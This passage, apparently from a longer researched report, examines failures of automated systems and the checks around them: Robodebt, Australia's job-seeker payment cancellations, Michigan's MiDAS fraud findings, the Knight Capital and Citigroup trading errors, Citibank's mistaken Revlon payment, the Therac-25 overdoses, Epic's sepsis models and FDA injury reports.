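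By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention legal risk and stated that legislation was unnecessary. It also left out averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice seemed to have reversed. Morrison has rejected its criticism of him. Cabinet expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this measure.

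The tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government kept using it. An appeal could correct one person's debt while the same rule produced thousands of others, so individual appeals are a poor remedy for an error in the rule itself. The Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were plain by early 2017. It also found that Alan Tudge, the minister then in charge, had abused his power by releasing information about benefit recipients to the media to discourage criticism.

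According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. In 2020, it decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

The effects of automation are hard to separate from those of the unlawful policy here. A clerk using averaging would have calculated the same false debt of $5,850, so the error came from the method rather than the software. The Commission nevertheless called automation "a key factor in the harm it did", because automation removed people from the process. A clerk who had to call employers could have handled far fewer cases and would often have found the missing payslips. Automation made it easy to send the demand without that work.

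### What Robodebt cost the government

Victims brought a class action in November 2019, and the court approved a first settlement in June 2021. Its terms included $112 million, part of it for legal costs, and a promise not to pursue certain invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. At that time, the victims' lawyers had not seen many of the documents that the Royal Commission later made public.

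Those documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. To prove it, the victims would have had to show that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew of or disregarded the likely harm. In September 2024, two class members applied to reopen the settlement, and the parties reached a new agreement a year later. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026.

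The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, including $35 million for the company that financed the case. Victims can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment and wait longer. Those with a recognised psychiatric illness can receive up to $50,000. If a Robodebt materially contributed to someone's death, close relatives and partners who became psychiatrically ill as a result can also claim. The administrators expect to finish the individual payments in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

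Because the parties settled, no court has found that particular officials committed misfeasance. Beach thought the government would have been unlikely to escape responsibility for what its officials did, but proving what each of them knew would have been harder.

The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered as claimants, far fewer than the 433,000 who received unlawful debts. It puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is more than the scheme was expected to save, though most of the cost came years after officials and ministers designed it.

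### When the law changed and the software did not

Another Australian benefits system that went wrong is the Targeted Compliance Framework, which is largely automated and follows fixed rules. Job seekers must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, and since 2018 the system has recorded their failures and applied penalties. After repeated failures, an official at Services Australia, the payments agency, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment at the final stage.

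Until April 2022, automatic cancellation matched the law, which said the official "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even when the person had no good excuse. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but came later the same day might deserve to keep the payment. But the software still cancelled the payment when the failure was recorded. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that the cancellations after the change were unlawful. There were 985, affecting 964 people, before the government paused them in July 2024.

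An official took part in every one of these decisions and could consider the excuse. But the software had no step for considering the penalty, although the law provided for one.

The Ombudsman traced the mistake to assumptions teams made about each other. At the employment department, the policy staff thought the lawyers understood how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Both the department and Services Australia believed that the amendment only supported existing practice. When Services Australia saw the draft in April 2021, it asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was critically important. It raised no further concerns after the meeting and could not produce a record of how it had reached that view.

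Quality checks also missed the error, because staff reviewed whether individual decisions followed the established process, and these decisions did. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024 but kept cancelling payments until July. The Ombudsman considered that the department had passed the risk to job seekers when it could have carried it itself.

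The people affected had little to fall back on, and each cancellation cost them at least four weeks of income. A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found that 46% of them were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of job seekers in the programme, and that 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

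A payment that was cancelled unlawfully might also have been cancelled under a lawful process. The department decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds of the total, and 604 people had received an average of about $1,445. The share of cases recommended for compensation is a rough estimate of how often proper use of the discretion would have changed the outcome, but the department was judging its own mistake, years later and often from incomplete files. The Ombudsman called the approach unfair because it left people to find old records and make a further claim for any additional losses.

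In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) promised to put human decision-makers into the process and to remove automation where the law requires it. The power behind the 964 cases is still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's head, Duggan, expects it to resume in early 2027, once the safeguards are in place. Two other powers, one to suspend payments and one to cancel them, came back into use on 26 October 2026, according to the department.

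### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The US state of Michigan already had a system that could accuse people of benefit fraud without human review. Its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to compare benefit claims with employers' wage records using fixed rules. In some cases, MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year, and treated the difference between this average and the person's claim as a sign of fraud.

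MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer, the system could issue a finding of fraud, even though it had no evidence of intent, which fraud normally requires. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefit, and the agency collected it from wages and tax refunds.

The state stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and began reviewing past ones. Of the first 22,000 or so, 93% were wrong. A fuller review later put the figure at about 85% of some 40,000 automatic findings. Where staff had played some part, about 44% of roughly 22,600 findings were wrong. The difference suggests that human involvement helped, although the two groups of cases may not have been alike. With an error rate that high, it was still a weak safeguard. Some of the people cleared of fraud had still been overpaid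 because of an honest mistake.

In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for taking their property without a fair hearing. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, when some claimants had been waiting about nine years.

### What inquiries can and cannot see

According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Australian government gave the Robodebt commission more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence over 303 hours of hearings. This evidence allowed the Commission to show that the legal warning came before the Cabinet paper that omitted it. Without proof of that order, Robodebt might have looked like an ordinary software mistake. The new settlement also indicates how much the documents were worth to the victims, since the extra compensation alone is more than four times the first settlement.

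Inquiries can compel only records that exist. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how many people had received the 14-page letter, because the format of its data made the number hard to extract. The counts of eligible and ineligible claimants came from HMRC's unaudited records. An inquiry's findings also do not decide legal liability. The Robodebt commission recommended civil and criminal investigations in a sealed chapter. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the chapter is now public.

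Inquiries follow failures, so these four cases don't show how often automated benefit decisions go wrong. HMRC also checks new claims against records of births, residency and immigration before paying them. If those checks work well, they prevent overpayments without cutting off an existing income, and they won't lead to an inquiry.

The National Audit Office also did not examine HMRC's other Child Benefit checks in detail. The travel data had made HMRC more accurate while the employment check was in place, though a reader who knew only about the 2025 rollout might conclude the opposite.

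## Regulators' findings on trading and payment errors

HMRC and the Australian government left the people they had wronged with much of the cost of their errors. A trading firm that sends a wrong order usually bears the loss itself, often within the hour, so it has a strong reason to install checks. Regulators' orders against two such firms, and court rulings on a bank's mistaken payment, show how checks failed. The systems in all three cases followed fixed rules or typed instructions, and the orders and rulings don't mention machine learning.

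Both trading firms settled with the regulators. Knight Capital settled without admitting or denying the findings, and Citigroup's London broker received a 30% discount on its fines for settling early. The facts about the bank payment come from a trial, and the two sides agreed on most of them.

### Old code on one server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the error to Power Peg, an old function of that program. A counter made Power Peg stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg would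 still stop.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the same orders started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked.

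Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Another part of its system had recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to the program that was sending them. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Staff could have prevented all of this before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 that morning, about an hour and a half before trading began, Knight's system sent employees 97 e-mails that named the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. While looking for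 the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second, and the loss averaged about $170,000 a second. Enforcing a limit that tight might have halted legitimate trading too often, but a $200 million limit would still have stopped the program in under a minute and a half.

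The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had already cost it. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. Other investors bore some of the loss. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones.

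### A $58 million order entered as $444 billion

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

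The trader checked the size in only one field. That field needed a price from an outside data feed, which was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The field then showed −58,000,000, close enough to the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole basket or click "Override soft warnings", and chose the override without reading the list. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the regulator responsible for the soundness of UK banks, counts 65 hard blocks among the 711 and describes the rest as soft.

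| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Stopped by the 646 soft warnings | 0 | $0 |
| Rejected by the trading system (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by other controls after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
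| Actually sold, across 283 partly filled orders | | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks removed 56% of the basket's value regardless of what the trader clicked. The soft warnings appeared in the same pop-up, to the same trader making the same mistake, and removed nothing. Few comparisons of the two kinds of check hold so much else constant. But this is a single incident, and it cannot show how often soft warnings work, because when a trader heeds one, there is no error for regulators to investigate.

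The long list was badly designed, but its length does not fully explain the failure. After the override, a second box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, and the trader clicked "OK". Habit may have played a part. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said the warning pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, internal auditors had found that managers were not monitoring overrides in the same order system.

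### Where to put a hard block

The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each company's shares separately. One cancelled any single order above $2 billion, and another cancelled any order above 200 million shares. A basket of several hundred orders could therefore pass whatever its total value, as long as each order was below the limits. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on a basket's total value since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket.

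In London, Citigroup had only a soft warning on the basket's total value, set at $100 million. Because the data feed was down, the warning message was that the basket's value could not be found, and the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see it. Citigroup also had a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading, but applied it only to orders sent straight to an exchange, not to those sent through its trading algorithm. If the block had applied to both, it would also have cancelled everything.

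Even a well-placed hard block catches only very large errors. Under a $4 billion limit, the trader could have entered a basket almost 69 times the intended size and still sold it. A $100 million limit would have caught far more mistakes, but it would also have stopped any legitimate basket above that size until someone released it. An operator can reasonably use warnings for unusual orders and keep hard blocks for absurd ones, if traders see few enough warnings to read them.

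Firms also have to maintain their limits. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 5%. In March 2020, it raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the error, during which the control suspended only eight orders. In a separate quoting system, the maximum order size was not a real hard block, because traders could raise it themselves. They changed it about 985 times in 14 months, including 31 increases, without knowing that the firm's policy required approval.

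Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London 11 days after the error and cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

### Why Citigroup lost a tenth of what Knight did

The trading algorithm was set to spread the sales over the day. It sold $1.4 billion in just under 14 minutes, which was 24 times the intended order but 0.3% of the order entered. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Firms spread large orders mainly to get better prices, but here the slower pace also gave the trader time to find the mistake.

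The staff responsible for monitoring such errors did not find the error. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about very large orders. As prices fell, that desk phoned other traders and checked the news to learn what was happening. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices that orders had been suspended. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

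The trader noticed the error on a risk screen at 09:07, 11 minutes after the pop-up, and needed several attempts to cancel. Catching it was as much a matter of lucky timing as of a safeguard. At Knight's pace, about a million trades would have gone through in 11 minutes.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million. Together the fines exceeded the trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was much smaller than its trading loss. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), which advised on the case, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The FCA started its calculation from the revenue the desks had earned since May 2013, when New York got its block, so its fine reflected the nine years without the block and not only the loss from one morning.

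### Three people approve the same mistake

Citibank, another Citigroup company, had more human review than either trading desk when it made its mistaken payment. It administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them $894 million of its own money, according to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

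The easiest way to pay the interest in Citibank's software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. By default, the software sent both the interest and the principal out of the bank. To keep the principal inside, staff had to tick three boxes, marked PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, and enter the internal account number for each, but they ticked only PRINCIPAL. The manual explained the procedure correctly, but the screen gave little indication that the other two boxes mattered. Lowenstein's *Citibank’s $900 Million Black Swan*, a law firm's commentary, calls them "cryptic additions".

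One employee entered the payment, a second checked it and a senior manager approved it. All three believed that ticking PRINCIPAL was enough. Before the money left, the software warned that funds would go out of the bank and asked whether to continue. The employee had good reason to click "YES" because the interest was supposed to leave. The warning did not give the amount, so it would have been the same for the correct payment of $7.8 million as for the mistaken one of $902 million.

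The SEC thought that a written procedure for double-checking the new code could have averted the whole event at Knight. A second technician there could have compared the eight servers with a list of what should be on them. At Citibank, two people checked the first one's work and missed the error because they compared the screen with their own understanding of it, which was wrong in the same way as their colleague's. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the payment as well.

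Comparing the outgoing payment with Revlon's own would have exposed the mistake. Revlon had sent only enough to cover the interest, so Citibank was about to send out $894 million that it had not received. Citibank reconciled incoming and outgoing payments only the following morning, when an employee quickly saw the discrepancy, about 15 hours too late. HMRC made a similar choice when it moved its employment check to after it had suspended payments.

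A similar comparison was possible in the other cases. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its program with those entering it. At Citigroup, the client's trade had created an exposure of about $1 billion, so a $444 billion hedge could not have been sensible. Such checks do not rely on someone noticing that a screen looks odd, but operators have to allow for legitimate mismatches, such as when a bank deliberately advances its own money.

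### Getting the money back

Citibank began asking for its money back the next afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten other managers, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused. They had good reason to keep the money, because Revlon seemed close to insolvency and the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

The law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake, as Park (2022), one of the appeal judges, explains in his separate opinion, *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020*. New York has an exception called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep money a debtor owes it, even if a third party paid it by mistake, so long as the creditor did not deceive anyone and had no notice of the mistake. The exception lets people who receive a wire transfer treat it as final.

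In February 2021 the trial judge ruled for the ten managers. Their clients were owed the money and had received exactly the right amount, which made a deliberate repayment seem plausible. In the judge's view, nothing had put the managers on notice of an error. Four managers had learned of the payment before they received Citibank's recall notice. The judge considered that these four had made reasonable enquiries by checking that several of their clients had been paid in full.

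The appeals court vacated that judgment in September 2022 for two reasons. First, it held that a prudent investor would have asked whether the payment was a mistake, because lenders had not received the advance notice of early repayment that the loan agreement required, and Revlon appeared unable to pay. Yet no manager had called Citibank or Revlon. Second, it held that the exception covers only money the creditor is already entitled to, and Revlon's loan was not due for another three years.

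The courts agreed on nearly all the facts but reached opposite results, the later one two years after the payment. So an operator can't assume it will recover a mistaken transfer just because the mistake is obvious afterwards. Citibank also had advantages that many senders lack. It knew who had the money, the recipients were professional investors within the court's jurisdiction, and the trial judge quickly barred them from moving it.

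Payments like this are rare but not unique. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) cites a brief in the case that counted five publicly reported mistaken wires since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars. Banks have little reason to publicise mistaken payments that recipients return, so the true number may well be higher.

### Warnings the firms already had

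Knight and Citigroup both risked large losses of their own, yet they lacked blocks that they already used elsewhere. Knight automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, and Citigroup had its New York block. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the blocks were missing.

The firms seem instead to have underestimated the chance of an error. When Knight assessed its controls in 2011, it listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not ask what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. That October it lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk kept trading with test data left over from a weekend drill. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Citigroup had more warning, since its supervisors and internal auditors repeatedly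 criticised its trading controls from 2018. It was working through a long list of repairs when the error occurred.

One of Citigroup's earlier incidents began in January 2021, when it switched off some controls in the program that sent orders to exchanges, because another system already performed the same checks. A software bug disabled further controls at the same time, including the one that caught duplicate orders. In May the program began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share, and it produced more than a million before staff shut it off. The exchange had noticed the abnormal orders, but Citigroup's monitoring staff had not, because the disabled control no longer sent them alerts.

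## Field studies and injury reports on clinical systems

Citigroup switched off some trading controls because another system already performed the same checks. The maker of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, used similar reasoning when it left out hardware that could block the beam and relied on software instead. The software used no machine learning. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

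### How the Therac-25 overdosed patients

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and a filter spread and weakened the X-rays that came out. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam fired with the turntable in the wrong position, it hit the patient at full strength.

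The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, which amounted to a hard block. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left them out of the Therac-25, so the program that positioned the equipment was also the main check on its position. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 contained the same software error that later caused two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks limited the consequences.

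The error was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of several tasks in the program finished first. In Tyler in March 1986, it unfolded like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and filled in the rest of the screen. The program chose the strong beam and began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
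3. The task that set the beam had stopped looking for changes after the first magnet, so it missed the correction and kept the strong beam.
4. A separate task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The screen showed an electron treatment. The operator switched on the beam, which hit the patient with no target or filter in the way.

The machine paused after delivering the first overdose and displayed "Malfunction 54". The documentation explained this only as a "dose input 2" error, according to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin. The screen also wrongly showed that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator, used to frequent and mostly harmless malfunction messages, overrode the pause by pressing the key to proceed and gave the patient a second overdose. The patient died five months later. In April the same sequence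 killed a second patient at the hospital.

The hospital's physicist and the operator found the cause by practising the correction until they could reproduce the malfunction. The malfunction appeared only when someone typed quickly, so a tester who entered the data slowly and carefully would not have seen it.

The last overdose, in Washington State, had a different cause. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped its check of the turntable. Fixing the Tyler error would not have prevented this overdose. An interlock that sensed the turntable's position could have prevented the overdoses from both errors, even if nobody knew about either error.

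AECL was slow to accept that its machine was at fault. After the first injury, in Georgia, it told the hospital that such an overdose was impossible. When a patient in Ontario was injured weeks later, its engineers could not reproduce the fault, so they blamed a switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. They told the Tyler hospital that they knew of no other overdoses. After the second Tyler accident, AECL first had hospitals disable the cursor-up key. It agreed to an independent hardware shutdown only after long exchanges with American and Canadian regulators.

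Each hospital saw one or two strange injuries, and only AECL was in a position to connect them early. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that the history also has gaps because nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner add that coding errors like these are unusual. Most computer-related accidents have involved software that correctly followed an incomplete specification, as with the Australian payment cancellations. In her retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson warns that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

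### Epic's first sepsis model

Unlike the Therac-25, which acted directly on patients, most clinical software today only advises staff, so its effect depends on whether they respond. A much-studied example is the sepsis model from Epic, a company that makes electronic medical records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model used a regression, a form of machine learning, to estimate risk from a patient's records, and produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score exceeded a threshold, the hospital's system could alert staff, who could dismiss the alert.

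*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study, compared the model's past scores with outcomes for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it would have raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total). Only 843 of those 6,971 stays, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

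The figure of 843 overstates how useful the alerts were, because doctors had already treated most of these patients in time. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study's findings. The researchers thought their figures differed from the company's partly because Epic had trained the model on billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can appear to predict sepsis when it has only learned to detect signs that a clinician already suspects it.

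Later work supported that suspicion. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that some of the model's data seemed to encode clinicians' suspicions, and that the model did not appear to learn more from the records than the clinicians did. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

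The first version did have one encouraging result, in a randomised study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Emergency staff and pharmacists saw the alerts for only some patients. MetroHealth reported that those patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The pharmacists may have mattered as much as the score, because they were a second group who could act on each alert. A model with mediocre accuracy can therefore still help if a hospital organises a good response.

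### The second version

Epic began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Epic adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis for the new model, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, where 50% is no better than guessing. The new version scored 82% to 92% and the old one 65% to 84%. The new version did better at every site, and it typically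 flagged sepsis one to seven hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting it.

Two other studies ran the new model silently, so its alerts could not influence the treatment it was meant to predict. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it without local training at three Tufts network hospitals around Boston. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals.

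| Where | Version | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2021 study | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | 1 | 60% (fixed for comparison) | 7% to 14% |
| Four health systems | 2, locally trained | 60% (fixed for comparison) | 13% to 26% |
| Tufts | 2, no local training | 62% | 14.5% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2, locally trained | 82% | 11% |

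The second version is clearly better, but at least three in four of the patients it flags still do not have sepsis. This is largely because only about 3% of the Tufts patients developed sepsis, so even a modest false-alarm rate among the other 97% produces more false alarms than true ones.

The results also depend on what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 cases under one common definition and 2,366 under another, among the same patients. Under the first definition, accuracy fell from 89% to 75% when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. It did not fall when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. So the new model seems able to predict some sepsis before treatment starts, though part of its apparent accuracy still comes from doctors' behaviour.

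Hospitals can't assume that another hospital's settings will work for them. To catch 60% of cases, one system in the four-site study had to set its threshold at 14 and another at 37. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has had no blood count. At Michigan, this restriction excluded 30% of sepsis cases. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

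### Missed cases and false alarms

A missed case harms one patient, and how much depends on what staff would have done without the software. A missing alert changes nothing if a nurse checks the patient anyway, but if the nurse takes it as reassurance and checks later, the patient is worse off than in a hospital with no model. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality.

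A false alarm rarely does serious harm to the patient who triggers it, though that patient may get a blood test or unnecessary antibiotics. Much of the harm falls on other patients, because staff have less time for them and take the next alarm less seriously. Injury reports are unlikely to include this harm. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*).

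The number of false alarms also depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle and colleagues counted each patient once and found six false alerts for every true one. But a patient can trigger several alerts, and staff see them one at a time. When the researchers checked each hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. At five minutes per alert, a nurse would need about two hours to find one case.

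Counting each patient once also makes the model look more accurate. For patients who developed sepsis, this method uses the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, which is usually short. At Tufts, the model's accuracy was 86% by this method but 62% when judged hour by hour.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first to reduce the burden on staff. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm first, and the mute then hides the true one. Wong and colleagues still recommend muting, because staff could not handle the full volume of alerts. Hospitals that mute alerts should therefore measure how many true ones are hidden.

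### What injury reports can show

Hospitals and manufacturers also report injuries to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of these reports, reprinted by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The investigation's main example was TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 the company Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points.

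In the roughly three years before this change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between late 2021 and November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, at least ten of which involved injuries. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One described a puncture at the base of the skull, and two described strokes after damage to a major artery.

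Reports therefore rose roughly ninefold, from under three a year to about 25. But the FDA does not record how many operations had no problems. If surgeons had used TruDi three times as often, and staff had become three times as likely to report a problem, reports would have risen just as much without any change in the risk per operation. The agency also sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and it cautions that reports often lack detail and cannot establish blame by themselves.

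Both stroke patients sued in Texas. One alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, and that its president wanted AI in the device as a marketing tool. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims, and a court order keeps some supporting records confidential. The lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation.

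The same surgeon performed both operations and had received consulting fees from Acclarent. The two cases therefore can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other things they had in common. A court would also have to decide whether the machine-learning feature was involved, since TruDi already tracked instruments before 2021.

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming, though some of the reported errors may have had nothing to do with AI. Sixteen reports said that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed these reports and concluded that its device had missed an abnormal rhythm or pause in one case, and that some of the other reports came from problems with displaying data.

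Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because someone has identified a defect that needs correcting. Reuters cites a study that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Most AI devices reach the market without tests on patients, because manufacturers can cite a similar older device instead. The early recalls suggest that some hospitals were the first to discover faults that testing could have found, though a recall may also be for a minor fault.

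Injury reports can also undercount failures. If a device misleads a surgeon who notices in time, or a monitor misses an abnormal rhythm that nobody else sees, there may be no report. The reports are therefore most useful as leads for investigation. The first Therac-25 injuries could have served as leads if someone had connected them.

### A safety net in Nairobi

The best evidence for clinical AI comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In 2025 Penda tested AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. The red pop-up is a soft warning, meaning the clinician must acknowledge it but can then continue without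 changing anything.

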